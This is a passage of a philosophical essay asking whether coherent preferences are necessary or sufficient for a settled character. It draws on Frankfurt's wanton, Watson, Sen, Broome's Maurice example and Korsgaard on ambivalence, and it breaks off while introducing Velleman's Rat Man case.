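# Coherent Preferences and Settled Character: Whether an Agent Needs the First to Have the Second

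## What coherent wants and a settled character are

An agent's preferences are coherent when they fit together into a single ranking of options, from most to least wanted. An agent has a settled character when it remains recognisably the same sort of agent over time, like someone who was honest ten years ago and still is. Coherence is a central notion in decision theory, the study of the reasoning behind choice. Character is a much older topic, which philosophers have discussed since Plato. The question of whether an agent needs coherent preferences to have a settled character applies to people, and now also to artificial systems.

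Coherent wants and a settled character are easy to confuse, partly because "consistent" is the everyday word for both. A consistent person may be someone whose wants do not clash, or someone who wants today what she wanted last month. The evidence overlaps too, since an observer learns about both largely by watching what a person repeatedly chooses. Some influential theories also assume both. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that stable, well-behaved preferences could explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing, all of which look like changes in what people want. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), they attributed the changes in behaviour to prices and incomes rather than to changes in preferences. But preferences can be well-behaved, meaning that they fit together, without being stable over time, and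 vice versa.

### Preferences and their order

A preference is a disposition to choose or favour one option over another. It is comparative, so liking Cardiff counts as a preference only if you like it more than something else, such as Bangkok. Theorists disagree about what lies behind the disposition. On the "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, talk of preferences merely summarises patterns of choice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. Some who think of preferences as states of mind deny that machines have them, even when a machine's behaviour fits a ranking. Defining preferences as dispositions does not settle this question, so we can ask whether a machine's preferences are coherent without first deciding whether it has a mind.

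Suppose a traveller choosing between holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Her preferences are transitive if she also prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam. If she prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff instead, her preferences are cyclic. Her preferences are complete if, for any two of the three cities, she either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Being indifferent means judging the two equally good, so a traveller who has no view on how Bangkok compares with Amsterdam has incomplete preferences.

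A coherent ordering is a set of preferences that is transitive and, in the strict sense of the term, also complete. A utility function assigns numbers to options, with a higher number for whichever option the agent prefers and equal numbers where it is indifferent. For a finite set of options, a utility function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Without cycles or gaps, the options can be put in order, perhaps with ties, and numbered accordingly. With a cycle, Cardiff's number would have to be higher than Bangkok's, Bangkok's higher than Amsterdam's, and Amsterdam's higher than Cardiff's, so Cardiff's number would have to be higher than itself. A gap also rules out a utility function, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal, so assigning them would imply a preference or an indifference that the traveller does not have.

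The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this traveller's preferences, and so do 100, 2 and −7, because only their order matters. To measure how much she prefers one city to another, decision theorists use lotteries. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a gamble with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is at ¾ on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, since ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾. This measurement requires further conditions on her preferences between gambles, while coherence as just defined concerns only the ordering.

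Both conditions are controversial as requirements of rationality. It is far from obvious that a sensible person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, and many philosophers hold that rationality does not require having a view. Following Richard Jeffrey, most decision theorists require only that the gaps can be filled without breaking transitivity. Transitivity has stronger defences. The best known is the "money pump" argument, that a trader could drain money from anyone with cyclic preferences by selling her one swap after another.

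Coherence is a property of the traveller's preferences at one moment. She may rank Cardiff first in May and last in June, and her preferences can be perfectly coherent in both months. Her preferences are stable if she reaches the same verdict when she compares the same options again later.

Coherence limits how preferences can change. Say someone ranks three brands of mustard A, B, C, and then tires of A and comes to like C better. She cannot reverse only that comparison, because preferring A to B, B to C and C to A is a cycle. At least one other comparison has to change too, and the new ranking might be C, A, B or C, B, A. But requiring each new ranking to be coherent doesn't limit how often her preferences change, or how much.

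### What lasts when a character lasts

Stable preferences are one thing that might persist in an agent. "Lasting character" usually means something broader, and the term is ambiguous.

Dispositional character consists of lasting patterns in how an agent feels, chooses and responds, whether or not the agent approves of them. The standard example is honesty, a tendency to tell the truth when asked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* describes such traits as relatively stable and long-term, and also as robust, meaning that they show up across different situations. A man who has snapped at waiters, cyclists and his own children for thirty years has a short temper as part of his dispositional character, even though he is ashamed of himself each time.

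Endorsed character consists of the lasting commitments and cares that an agent stands behind as its own. Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account of standing behind a desire. In 1971 he observed that people have desires about their desires, and that a person identifies with a desire when she wants to have it and wants it to move her to act. He called an agent that does not care which of its desires moves it a wanton. Michael Bratman's later account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* presents alongside Frankfurt's, gives more weight to time. Bratman holds that people adopt "self-governing policies" about which of their desires to count as reasons when they deliberate. These policies help unify an agent over time, though the agent can re-examine and revise them.

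Suppose a woman stopped drinking ten years ago and still wants a drink most evenings. The craving has lasted, so it belongs to her dispositional character. Her policy of giving the craving no weight has also lasted, and she would cite that policy if asked what she stands for. The question of whether her character is settled therefore has two answers, one about the craving and one about the policy. They could differ, because the craving might fade while the policy stayed, or she might give up the policy and drink.

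Identity over time is a separate matter: being one and the same individual at two times. A woman of fifty who points to a child in an old class photograph and says "That's me" may be right even if the child was timid and devout and she is neither. Philosophers separate the question of what sort of person someone is from the question of whether she still exists, but everyday speech blurs the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* gives the example of Baffles, who loses much of her memory or changes dramatically in character. Her friends may wonder whether she is "still the same person", meaning the same sort of person, and that question only makes sense if Baffles still exists.

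Psychological-continuity theories do tie a person's existence over time to psychology. They hold that a future being is you if it inherits its mental features, such as beliefs, memories and preferences, from yours in the right way. But a person can inherit a character and still change it gradually, as the child in the photograph did. On rival views, which base identity on the body or the organism, character plays no part in identity. So on either kind of view, evidence that someone is the same individual as before is not by itself evidence that her character has lasted.

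### Three ways of needing coherence

Swartz (1997), in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, defines a necessary condition as one whose absence guarantees the absence of the thing it is a condition for, and a sufficient condition as one whose presence guarantees that thing. Having four sides is necessary for being a square but not sufficient, since a trapezoid also has four sides. The claim that coherent preferences are necessary for a settled character therefore means that every agent with a settled character has coherent preferences. It leaves open whether coherent preferences are sufficient for a settled character.

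"Necessary" still covers several relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* (2003) illustrates some of them with the sentence "If Lambert was present, it was a good seminar". If Lambert's lively contributions make seminars good, his presence is a reason why the seminar was good. If he says little but is skilled at choosing good seminars, his presence is only a reason to think that it was good. Definitions involve a third relation, since having four sides is part of what a square is, not a cause of a figure's being square or just evidence that it is. The claim that a settled character requires coherent wants could therefore be causal, evidential or conceptual.

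The conceptual claim is that coherent preferences are part of what a settled character is. A single possible counterexample, even an imaginary one, would refute it. The most direct support comes from Donald Davidson, who compared "preferred to" with "longer than". He asked what it would mean to measure length with a number if length were not transitive, and concluded that interpreters must likewise read "preferred to" as transitive. If he is right, an agent that seems to have cyclic preferences does not really have them. This establishes the conceptual claim only if a settled character consists of preferences or at least cannot exist without transitive ones. That premise is doubtful, because much of character lies in ways of feeling and responding, such as a short temper, that are not rankings.

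The causal claim is that a character would not last without coherent preferences, perhaps because an agent whose wants conflict gets pulled one way and then another until no pattern survives. Imaginary cases have little force against this claim, because something can be necessary in practice without being part of a definition. People die without air, for example, though air is not part of the definition of a human being. Testing the claim would require evidence about whether actual agents with less coherent preferences have less durable characters, and whether the incoherence is the cause. The answer could differ between kinds of agent, since a mechanism that keeps a machine's behaviour steady might have no counterpart in people, and vice versa.

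The evidential claim is that nobody could recognise a character as settled without coherence. This is different from claiming that coherence is part of what a settled character is. A court may rightly identify a criminal by his fingerprints, but he would still be the same man if he lost his fingers. Coherence might likewise be only a useful sign of a settled character. Finding another reliable sign would be enough to refute the evidential claim.

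How much the evidential and conceptual claims differ depends on what it takes to have a mental state. Daniel Dennett holds that it is appropriate to attribute mental states to something when doing so helps predict its behaviour successfully. If the same is true of character, then a character that no possible observer could use for prediction is hardly a character, and the two claims are nearly the same. Realists think the right internal states must also be present, so they can still distinguish the two claims.

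### Order without stability, and stability without order

A small example shows how order and stability relate. Every day, two agents each choose between A and B, between B and C, and between C and A. Neither is ever indifferent. An agent's three choices can form eight patterns, of which six are rankings and two are cycles.

Agent 1 draws one of the six rankings of A, B and C at random every morning, with equal probability, and keeps it until midnight. Agent 2 gives the same answers every day: A over B, B over C, and C over A.

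Agent 1 is coherent in the strict sense every day, because some utility function always represents its preferences, but that function is seldom the previous day's. Its choice between any two options matches the previous day's only half the time, which is no better than chance. Its favourite option stays the same one day in three, and its whole ranking one day in six. No utility function represents Agent 2's preferences on any day, yet someone who has watched it for one day can predict every answer it will ever give. If predictive success justifies attributing preferences to an agent over time, Agent 2 is the better candidate, and its lack of transitivity doesn't make it harder to predict.

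So an agent can have either order or stability without the other. It could also have both, by always ranking A, B, C in that order, or neither, by switching at random between the two cycles. Order and stability are therefore logically independent, and we can't infer whether an agent has one from whether it has the other.

The two agents are harder to tell apart in a laboratory than on paper. An experimenter who asks Agent 1 one question a day could mistake it for Agent 2. Suppose its ranking is C, A, B on Monday, so it picks A over B. On Tuesday its ranking is B, A, C, and it picks B over C. On Wednesday its ranking is C, B, A, and it picks C over A. These answers form the same cycle as Agent 2's, although Agent 1 was coherent the whole time. Each answer is equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, and two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles, so this will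 happen a quarter of the time. The experimenter could avoid the confusion by asking all three questions on the same day.

The independence result also rests on an assumption about how to describe the options. Defenders of cyclic preferences, Larry Temkin among them, point to cases where different features stand out in different comparisons, such as speed between cars A and B, safety between B and C, and beauty between A and C. John Broome answers that if the comparison changes how the agent sees a car, the description of the option should include that change. For Agent 2, "A when the alternative is B" would then be a different option from "A when the alternative is C", so its three answers would concern three separate pairs and no longer form a cycle. Redescription would also make Agent 1 stable, because it could have one lasting ranking of "A on Monday", "A on Tuesday" and so on. Some redescriptions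 are fair, because context often matters to people. But if every redescription were allowed, any pattern of choice would count as both coherent and stable.

The example does not prove that Agent 2 has a character. Gilbert Ryle thought that to ascribe a trait to someone is just to assert a set of conditionals about her behaviour. Agent 2 satisfies some conditionals of this kind, such as taking A if offered A and B, so by Ryle's standard it would have at least the beginnings of a character. But *Two Senses of “Why”*, a paper on how traits explain action, counts Ryle's proposal among the theories of traits that fail, and the standard is easy to meet, since a coin-sorting machine satisfies such conditionals too. Traits in the ordinary sense also extend across many sorts of situation, and Agent 2 only ever meets one. Nothing in the description gives Agent 2 any attitude to its own choices, so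 the example doesn't show that it has an endorsed character either. Nor does the example prove that Agent 1 lacks a character. Agent 1 might always be honest about whatever ranking it has drawn that morning, and its capriciousness about A, B and C has itself been perfectly regular.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of transitivity includes a more realistic case similar to Agent 2. A woman is choosing between three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each containing a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ball is prettier and the others are equally nice. She prefers box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one. The case requires her to find some balls equally attractive even though she would rank them differently against a third. For instance, she finds the red ball in box 3 neither better nor worse than either of the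 other reds, though she prefers the red ball in box 1 to the one in box 2. Her cycle comes from applying her taste the same way each time, and it could recur every December without making her any less recognisably herself. If so, the strongest form of the conceptual claim, that any cycle of preferences rules out a settled character, is false. A defender could retreat to the narrower claim that the preferences that make up someone's character must be coherent. Testing that claim requires cases in which the incoherence lies in what the person cares about most.

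## Ordered wants without a settled character

Coherent preferences may not be sufficient for a settled character, which is a separate question from whether they are necessary for one. An agent might rank everything it could do, without a cycle or gap, and still not stand for anything. The best-known argument for this comes from Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, reprinted in Gary Watson's *Free Will* (1982). Frankfurt was writing about freedom, not decision theory, so his argument needs some adapting.

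### Frankfurt's wanton

A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as eat or stay in bed. Frankfurt uses "desire" broadly, so that people can have desires they are unaware of or would rather die than act on. He defines a person's will as the desire that moves her to act, or would if she acted. Her will can differ from her intention, as when a woman firmly intends to get up at six but her desire to stay in bed is stronger.

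A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats drug addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what the craving was like. He wants to want the drug but has no wish to take it, and might even arrange things so that he couldn't.

The physician wants to feel the craving but does not want to act on it. Someone who wants a particular desire to move her to act has a second-order volition. Frankfurt describes a man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. The man must already have that desire, but it may not prevail over his others. For Frankfurt, having second-order volitions is essential to being a person, and an agent that has desires but no second-order volitions is a wanton. By this definition, animals and very young children are wantons, and adults may act wantonly from time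 to time.

Frankfurt compares two drug addicts who have the same physiological condition and who both always give in. The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he wants the desire to abstain to move him, so he is defeated when the craving wins. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires, and may plan carefully how to get the drug, but he has no preference about which desire wins. Frankfurt later adds a willing addict, who is delighted with his condition and would take steps to renew the craving if it began to fade. A record of only whether each man took the drug would be the same for all three.

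Frankfurt allows that a wanton, who never considers whether his desires are desirable, may deliberate before acting and reason very well about how to get what he wants. Frankfurt doesn't discuss transitivity or completeness, but we can add them to his description. The wanton addict might rank the drug above food, food above money and money above sleep, and rank all his other options just as consistently. A utility function would then represent his preferences, and he could pursue them with great skill. He would still endorse none of them, so he would have no endorsed character.

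Yet a wanton may have a very stable temperament. Dogs are wantons by Frankfurt's definition, and a dog can be greedy, timid and fond of children all its life. Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* extends the idea of a wanton beyond desire to agents who act on sentiment, conviction or principle in the same unselfconscious way. A wanton might keep his promises for fifty years simply because he is inclined to.

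Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, argues that traits people disown still belong to them. He considers people who are greedy or envious but disapprove of it, and who control it so well that they behave perfectly. Their greed is still theirs and still matters to a moral assessment of them, he argues, partly because it keeps occurring to them and partly because others have reason to care whether it does. He also imagines a husband who never thinks spontaneously of his wife's feelings when he makes plans, knows this, and carefully reminds himself each time. Both the thoughtlessness and the practice of correcting it may last for decades. A wanton could be just as thoughtless, but he could not disapprove of it and resolve to correct it. Frankfurt's case therefore shows that an agent can have coherent preferences without an endorsed character, but not that an agent can have them without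 a dispositional character.

In a different case, an agent can have coherent preferences without dispositional character. Suppose Agent 1 draws a new ranking every morning of everything it might care about, not just of A, B and C. On Monday it puts honesty above profit and friendship above comfort, and on Tuesday it reverses both. Its preferences are coherent every day, but someone who knew it for a year would find no lasting honesty, greed or loyalty, only volatility. It might even have second-order volitions, since Frankfurt notes that people can form these capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake. If its volitions lasted only a day, it would not be a wanton that day, but it would have no lasting commitments.

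### Watson's objection

The wanton addict's preferences are incomplete if his options include being moved by his craving or by his aversion to it, as well as taking the drug or abstaining. Completeness would require him to prefer one of these motives or be indifferent between them, and Frankfurt denies that he does either. Frankfurt thinks even calling the wanton neutral would be misleading, because it suggests that he finds the two desires equally acceptable, when he has no view of them. Someone who believes that ordered preferences are enough for character could therefore reply that the wanton's preferences are not completely ordered, and that he would have an endorsed character if they were.

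An argument in Watson (1975), *Free Agency*, counts against this reply. Watson asks whether someone could also be a wanton about her second-order volitions. Suppose we fill the gap by giving the wanton addict a desire that his desire to abstain should win. Watson argues that second-order volitions are simply desires, so this only adds a third desire to the two he already had, and he may not care whether the new one is satisfied. The same would be true of a third-order desire, and of any higher-order desire we added after it.

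Frankfurt foresaw the regress in his 1971 essay. He wrote that when a person identifies "decisively" with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, so no question about a third-order desire remains. Watson calls this arbitrary, since refusing to form further higher-order desires does not explain why the highest one is especially one's own. Piper adds that nobody can simply decide whether any questions remain, because being decisive about an unresolved matter does not resolve it.

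Frankfurt responded in a later essay, *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, which Peeters discusses in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. He compared identifying with a desire to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures could go on checking the total indefinitely, but at some point she decides that no further checking is warranted. She can decide this without judging that she would never find a mistake, a point made in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. The comparison partly answers Watson's complaint. If she has got the same total three times, she has a reason to stop, so stopping is not arbitrary even if the total turns out to be wrong. But identification now depends on the reason and the decision, where Frankfurt had originally relied on higher-order desires. He later put more weight on wholeheartedness, his term for being undivided about what one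 wants to be moved by. Peeters accepts that Frankfurt's later accounts stop the regress, but denies that they explain what makes a human being a person.

Watson's own proposal replaces levels of desire with separate sources of motivation. Some of our desires arise from our judgements about what is good, and others arise regardless of them. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see no value at all in the injury, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that she would put forward, when calm and not deceiving herself, as defining a good and defensible life. So "what she most wants" can mean either what she desires most strongly or what she values most.

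Watson thinks that an agent with values must rank states of affairs by their worth, but this ranking can differ from the one that fits the agent's behaviour. A kleptomaniac might be consistent about which shops he prefers to steal from, and we could not infer from this whether he thinks stealing is worthwhile. Frankfurt and Watson disagree about what turns a desire into a commitment, but on both accounts an agent could have perfectly ordered desires and no commitments.

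### One ranking and several jobs

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen objects that economists often expect one preference ordering to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done, and describe what he actually chooses. A person described this way may be rational in the limited sense that his choices are consistent, but Sen writes that he "must be a bit of a fool" if he has no use for the distinctions between these things. The passage appears in *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006).

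A nurse stays on unpaid after her shift to sit with a dying patient. Staying ranks above going home both in her choice and by her sense of duty. Going home may rank higher for her welfare, because she is exhausted, and for her financial interests. An economist who infers her welfare from her choice must conclude that staying was better for her. That conclusion leaves out that she gave something up for the patient, which is what we would most naturally mention in describing her character.

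The economist John Harsanyi had already distinguished a person's ethical preferences from her subjective ones, giving her two orderings. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) reports that Sen saw this as progress but noted that it gives no basis for choosing when the two orderings conflict. Sen proposed that we also need rankings of rankings to express our moral judgements. Suppose the nurse can stay, go home or go to a party. If we ignore ties, there are six ways to rank these options, and she can rank those six rankings by how good it would be to live by them. She might prefer the party to staying, but judge that a ranking with staying at the top would be better to live by than her own. Her ranking of rankings then expresses her wish to be more devoted, which her ranking of the three options cannot.

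A ranking of rankings closely resembles a second-order volition, and Watson's question applies to it too, since the nurse might have such a ranking and not care about it. Because it is still an ordering, Sen's argument is compatible with describing people by orderings, though it counts against using a single ordering for every purpose.

Daniel Hausman recommends using "preference" only for a ranking of options that takes everything into account, including duty. The nurse's commitment to her patient then helps explain why she prefers to stay, and doesn't compete with her preferences. This answers Sen's complaint that economists confuse different things by giving them one name, provided that nobody treats the ranking as a measure of her welfare.

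But an all-things-considered ranking leaves out the reasons behind it, which are much of what we want to know about someone's character. Suppose one of the nurse's colleagues makes the same choices as she does whenever the hospital asks for volunteers, but stays late because he can't stand his flat. They rank staying and going home identically, though she is devoted and he is not. Someone who thinks an ordering can capture character may answer that their rankings would differ on a longer list of options, since he would leave if he had somewhere nicer to go. This is a good answer, but it means that whether a ranking captures character depends on how finely we describe the options.

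### Maurice's holidays

*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) sets out John Broome's argument about what goes wrong if we can describe options as finely as we like. In Broome's example, a man called Maurice prefers Rome to mountaineering, home to Rome, and mountaineering to home, so his preferences appear to be cyclic.

Maurice can explain his three choices. He is timid, so he would rather visit Rome than climb a mountain, and he would rather stay at home than do either. But he is ashamed of his timidity, and staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward. He would feel no such shame about staying at home after turning down Rome. If we write H_R for staying at home when the alternative is Rome, and H_M for staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering, his ranking from best to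 worst is H_R, Rome, mountaineering, H_M. This ranking fits all three choices and contains no cycle.

Redescription seems fair both here and in a similar example of Sen's. A guest chooses between two pieces of fruit, and her host will have the one she leaves. She picks a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when offered the two apples, she politely takes the small one. Nobody would call her confused, because taking the big apple and leaving her host the small one is a different act from taking the big apple and leaving the orange.

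But the same method works for anyone, as it did for Agent 2. If we always describe an option partly by the alternative it was paired with, three choices between pairs involve six options, each of which occurs in only one choice. Assigning 1 to each option the agent took and 0 to each it turned down then gives a utility function that fits every choice. Even someone who decided by tossing a coin would be certain to avoid preference cycles this way. If we hold the descriptions fixed and she tosses a coin for every possible pair among ten options, her chance of avoiding cycles is about one in ten million.

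This is why an ordering is easy to attribute. The utility function of ones and zeros only describes what the agent did. It can't be used to predict a choice from a new pair, because it doesn't cover those options, so it would not be evidence of any character, settled or otherwise. How the options are described therefore matters whenever someone claims to have found an ordering, whether by watching shoppers or by fitting utility functions to language models' answers.

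Broome argues against moderate Humeanism, the view that people may rationally prefer anything to anything as long as their preferences are consistent with one another. The view is named after David Hume, who thought it need not be unreasonable to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Broome argues that requiring preferences to be transitive is empty unless something limits how the options can be redescribed, and he suggests two possible limits.

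One possibility is to treat two options as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one. If looking like a coward is no reason to avoid staying at home, then H_R and H_M are the same option, and Maurice's preferences are cyclic after all. The other possibility is to let Maurice distinguish H_R from H_M but require him to be indifferent between them unless the difference justifies a preference. If it doesn't, he breaks this rule by ranking one first and the other last. Either way, some preferences count as irrational in themselves, which a Humean cannot accept. Mamou quotes Broome's conclusion in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) that a moderate Humean must either become an extreme one, who allows any pattern of preferences, or stop being a Humean.

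Other philosophers have looked for the limit in what the agent cares about. Mamou reports that Dreier would ask Maurice whether he prefers mountaineering because of how it compares with staying at home in particular. Maurice's preferences would be irrational if he hadn't noticed that they formed a cycle, or had noticed and didn't care. Dreier's test uses a choice Maurice could never actually face, between mountaineering and staying at home without the shame (H_R). If he would choose H_R, the shame was what made him prefer mountaineering, and the redescription is legitimate.

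Mamou replies with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick. Her choices make as much sense as Maurice's, but she fails Dreier's test because she would rather ski than stay at home whatever she had turned down. For her, Rome is the option that needs splitting in two. Mamou concludes that decision theory takes for granted a description of the options that captures what matters to the agent, and that we need a separate theory of which descriptions do.

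We therefore need to know more than an agent's choices to tell whether its preferences are coherent. Broome's limits require a judgement about which differences are worth caring about, while Dreier and Mamou require facts about what the agent does care about. In Maurice's case, the relevant facts are that he is timid and ashamed of it. These are facts about his character, so we have to know something of his character before we can work out his ordering. For many everyday choices, an ordinary description of the options is enough. But when we need facts about an agent's character to work out its ordering, we can't infer the character from the ordering without arguing in a circle.

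### Possible agents and actual ones

The wanton and the agent that redraws its ranking every morning are both imaginary. They are still enough to refute the claim that coherent preferences guarantee a settled character, as long as their descriptions are consistent. An inconsistency can be hard to spot. For example, it is easy to overlook that the wanton has no view of his own motives, which may make his description inconsistent if those motives are among the options he ranks.

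We can describe such agents consistently without knowing how common they are. In people, orderly preferences and second-order volitions might nearly always go together, perhaps because the same habit of reflection produces both. Frankfurt holds that only a rational creature can become critically aware of its own will. If the two usually go together, coherence would be useful evidence that someone has commitments, though not a guarantee. To find out, we would have to observe how consistently people choose and how long their commitments last. Frankfurt does not estimate how many adults are wantons, and writes only that "perhaps" some are.

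## Whether a divided person can have a settled character

Frankfurt's wanton has no commitments. It is less obvious whether people with conflicting commitments have a settled character. Suppose Ruth is a surgeon with two children. Every January a medical charity asks her to spend the spring operating in a field hospital abroad. She has agonised over the decision for twelve years, going in some years and staying home in others. She thinks of this work as her vocation and of her children as the centre of her life, and she disowns neither commitment.

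Ruth is ambivalent. *In Praise of Ambivalence* (Coates 2022) uses the name "Unificationists" for philosophers who regard ambivalence as a failure of well-functioning agency. Coates traces their view to Plato and Augustine, and counts Frankfurt and Christine Korsgaard among its recent defenders. If the Unificationists are right, part of who Ruth is will stay unsettled as long as she is torn.

### What a torn person really wants

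Not every inner conflict is ambivalence in Frankfurt's sense. The woman who stopped drinking ten years ago still craves a drink, but she has taken a side, so the conflict is between her and a desire she rejects. Ruth has not taken a side, and *Ambivalence* (Swindell, 2010) quotes Frankfurt's description of someone in her position, who neither prefers one alternative, nor prefers the other, nor likes them equally. Frankfurt calls this "a disease of the will". He thinks a healthy will is wholehearted, meaning the person is resolutely on one side of any such conflict. The person need not be enthusiastic about that side, because Frankfurt requires only an absence of restlessness or resistance.

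We can extend his argument to character as follows:

1. What a person really wants depends on which of her desires she identifies with.
2. An ambivalent person identifies with desires that conflict, and has not sided with either.
3. So there is no single answer to the question of what she really wants.
4. A person's endorsed character consists of what she really wants over a long period.
5. So someone who stays ambivalent has no endorsed character on the matter that divides her.

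Frankfurt argues for the first three steps, and the last two connect them with character. He sometimes writes that an ambivalent person does not know what he really wants. Feldman and Hazlett, in *In Defense of Ambivalence*, call this misleading, because it suggests that there is a fact the person has yet to discover. On Frankfurt's view, there is no fact about what Ruth really wants until she takes a side, so she could not learn it by soul-searching.

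But the question of what Ruth really wants may lack a single answer because it has two. She can't say definitely what she wants to do this spring, but she can say at once that she cares about her patients and her children. Frankfurt's account of caring supports her reply. Golden's *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* quotes lectures in which Frankfurt says that when we care about something, we want to go on wanting it and are disposed to refresh the desire if it fades. He adds that caring "integrates the self across time". Ruth keeps up surgical skills that she needs only in the field, and she keeps her Sundays free for her children, so she meets his description in both cases. If endorsed character consists of lasting cares, Ruth has an endorsed character, and the argument is wrong to look for a single thing that she really wants.

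The argument works better for someone who cannot decide whether she identifies with a desire at all. Swindell finds Frankfurt's account ambiguous between this failure and another, in which someone identifies with two desires but cannot decide which should move her. Ruth resembles one of Swindell's examples of the second kind, a man who wants both to raise children well and to devote himself to his career, and who accepts both desires but cannot rank them. A colleague of Ruth's might also long to work abroad but be unable to tell whether the longing is a vocation or just vanity, and so neither accept nor reject it. Frankfurt's conclusion seems right about him, because he does not stand behind the longing, however long it lasts.

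Scanlon noticed that, across twenty-five years of articles, Frankfurt's emphasis moved from the question of which desires are a person's own towards an ideal of psychic health. If wholeheartedness is what makes a commitment Ruth's own, then she lacks commitments. If it is a kind of health, she still has a character, though it may be an unhealthy one.

### An author for every action

Korsgaard (2008) starts from action rather than desire. In *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant*, first published in 1999, she contrasts two models of the soul. In the "Combat Model", which she attributes to Hume, reason and passion are independent forces that struggle for control. If action were only such a struggle, and Ruth boarded a plane because one urge had overpowered another, her boarding would be something that happened in her, like a sneeze. In the "Constitutional Model", reason and passion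 have different jobs, and together they produce something the person does.

She finds this model in Plato and Kant. Plato's *Republic* compares the soul to a city. The city has rulers, soldiers and producers, the soul has reason, spirit and appetite, and each is just when its parts do their own work. Socrates also argues that even a gang of thieves needs some justice among its members, or they could not act together. Korsgaard thinks the same holds within a person. A crowd becomes a city that can pass laws only when it has a constitution, and a collection of motives becomes an agent only when there is some way of deciding between them. Her argument runs:

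1. An action differs from a mere event in being attributable to a person.
2. A movement is attributable to a person only if it comes from her as a whole, and not from some force working in her.
3. It comes from her as a whole only if her constitution unifies her motives.
4. So only a unified agent can act.

Korsgaard's view bears on character because she also holds that an agent makes herself into the particular agent she is by conforming to the standards that make action possible. In her book *Self-Constitution* (2009), the agent makes herself out of "practical identities". *Backsliding and Bad Faith* quotes her definition of a practical identity as "a description under which you value yourself". Ruth has at least two, surgeon and mother. On this view, until she makes one agent out of them, there is no agent whose character could be settled.

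Korsgaard's argument gives Ruth a reason to have some way of deciding, but it doesn't show that she must stop being torn. A city can act after a close vote while the citizens who lost remain citizens and go on disagreeing. Ruth might likewise decide each January by a rule, such as going if the hospital has no other paediatric surgeon and both her children are well. Her going then comes from her as a whole, even if she aches for home all April. A defender of unity who insisted that she must stop feeling the defeated motive would have to say that she has never fully acted on any of these occasions, which is hard to believe of someone who packed, flew out and operated for three months.

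Talk of parts can also make division look worse than it is. Plato argued that the soul has parts from cases like that of Leontius, who wanted to look at some corpses and was disgusted with himself for wanting to. Feldman and Hazlett reply that one undivided person could both want to look and want not to look. It would be contradictory for Leontius to want to look and also not have that want, but wanting to look and wanting not to look are two different desires.

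### Being torn and choosing in cycles

An undivided will is not the same thing as a coherent set of preferences, though some of Frankfurt's remarks naturally suggest that it is. He sometimes writes as if an ordering would cure ambivalence, advising the ambivalent to give up "trying to have things both ways" and find a coherent order. In a passage that van Gils (2019) cites, Frankfurt says that a person's answer to the question of how to live consists of everything he cares about and how he ranks those things by importance.

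Suppose Ruth can stay at home, go for six weeks or go for three months. She puts six weeks first, home second and three months last. Her ranking is transitive and complete, but she may still be torn, because something she stands behind will suffer whichever option she takes. *In Defense of Ambivalence and Alienation* (Gunnarsson, 2014) calls this "residual ambivalence". The person has weighed everything and reached a verdict, but still feels what she gave up as a loss.

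An undivided person can also choose in cycles. The woman with the Christmas ornaments does, and nothing in her opposes any of her choices. So even if Frankfurt and Korsgaard are right that character requires an undivided will, it doesn't follow that character requires transitive preferences.

Completeness is closer to what Frankfurt has in mind. In a bad January, Ruth's preferences between going and staying have a gap. But a wholehearted person can have gaps too. A mother who would never consider leaving her children may have no view on how Bangkok compares with Amsterdam, and Frankfurt would find nothing wrong with her will. At most, his argument requires her to have ranked the few things she cares about most.

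Frank Jackson argued in 1985 that desires that seem to conflict can belong to a single consistent ranking. In his example, someone would like wine with dinner but decides against it because he would then be unable to mark a set of logic exercises. The man ranks an evening of marking first, an evening with wine second, and an evening with neither last. He wants the wine only in the sense that he ranks the second above the third. Feldman and Hazlett, in *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, accept that some conflicts are like this, but point out that the man has already made up his mind. When Ruth has reached no verdict, she has no ranking of going and staying for Jackson's account to start from.

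### The Rat Man

Ruth could try to become wholehearted by deciding that she is really a mother, and that her longing for the field hospital is left over from her youth. In *Identification and Identity*, first published in 2002, Velleman (2009) gives a reason to distrust this remedy. His example is the Rat Man, a patient with an obsessional neurosis whose case Freud published in 1909. According to Freud, the man had loved and hated his father for years, and his personality was divided into a loving self and a hating one.

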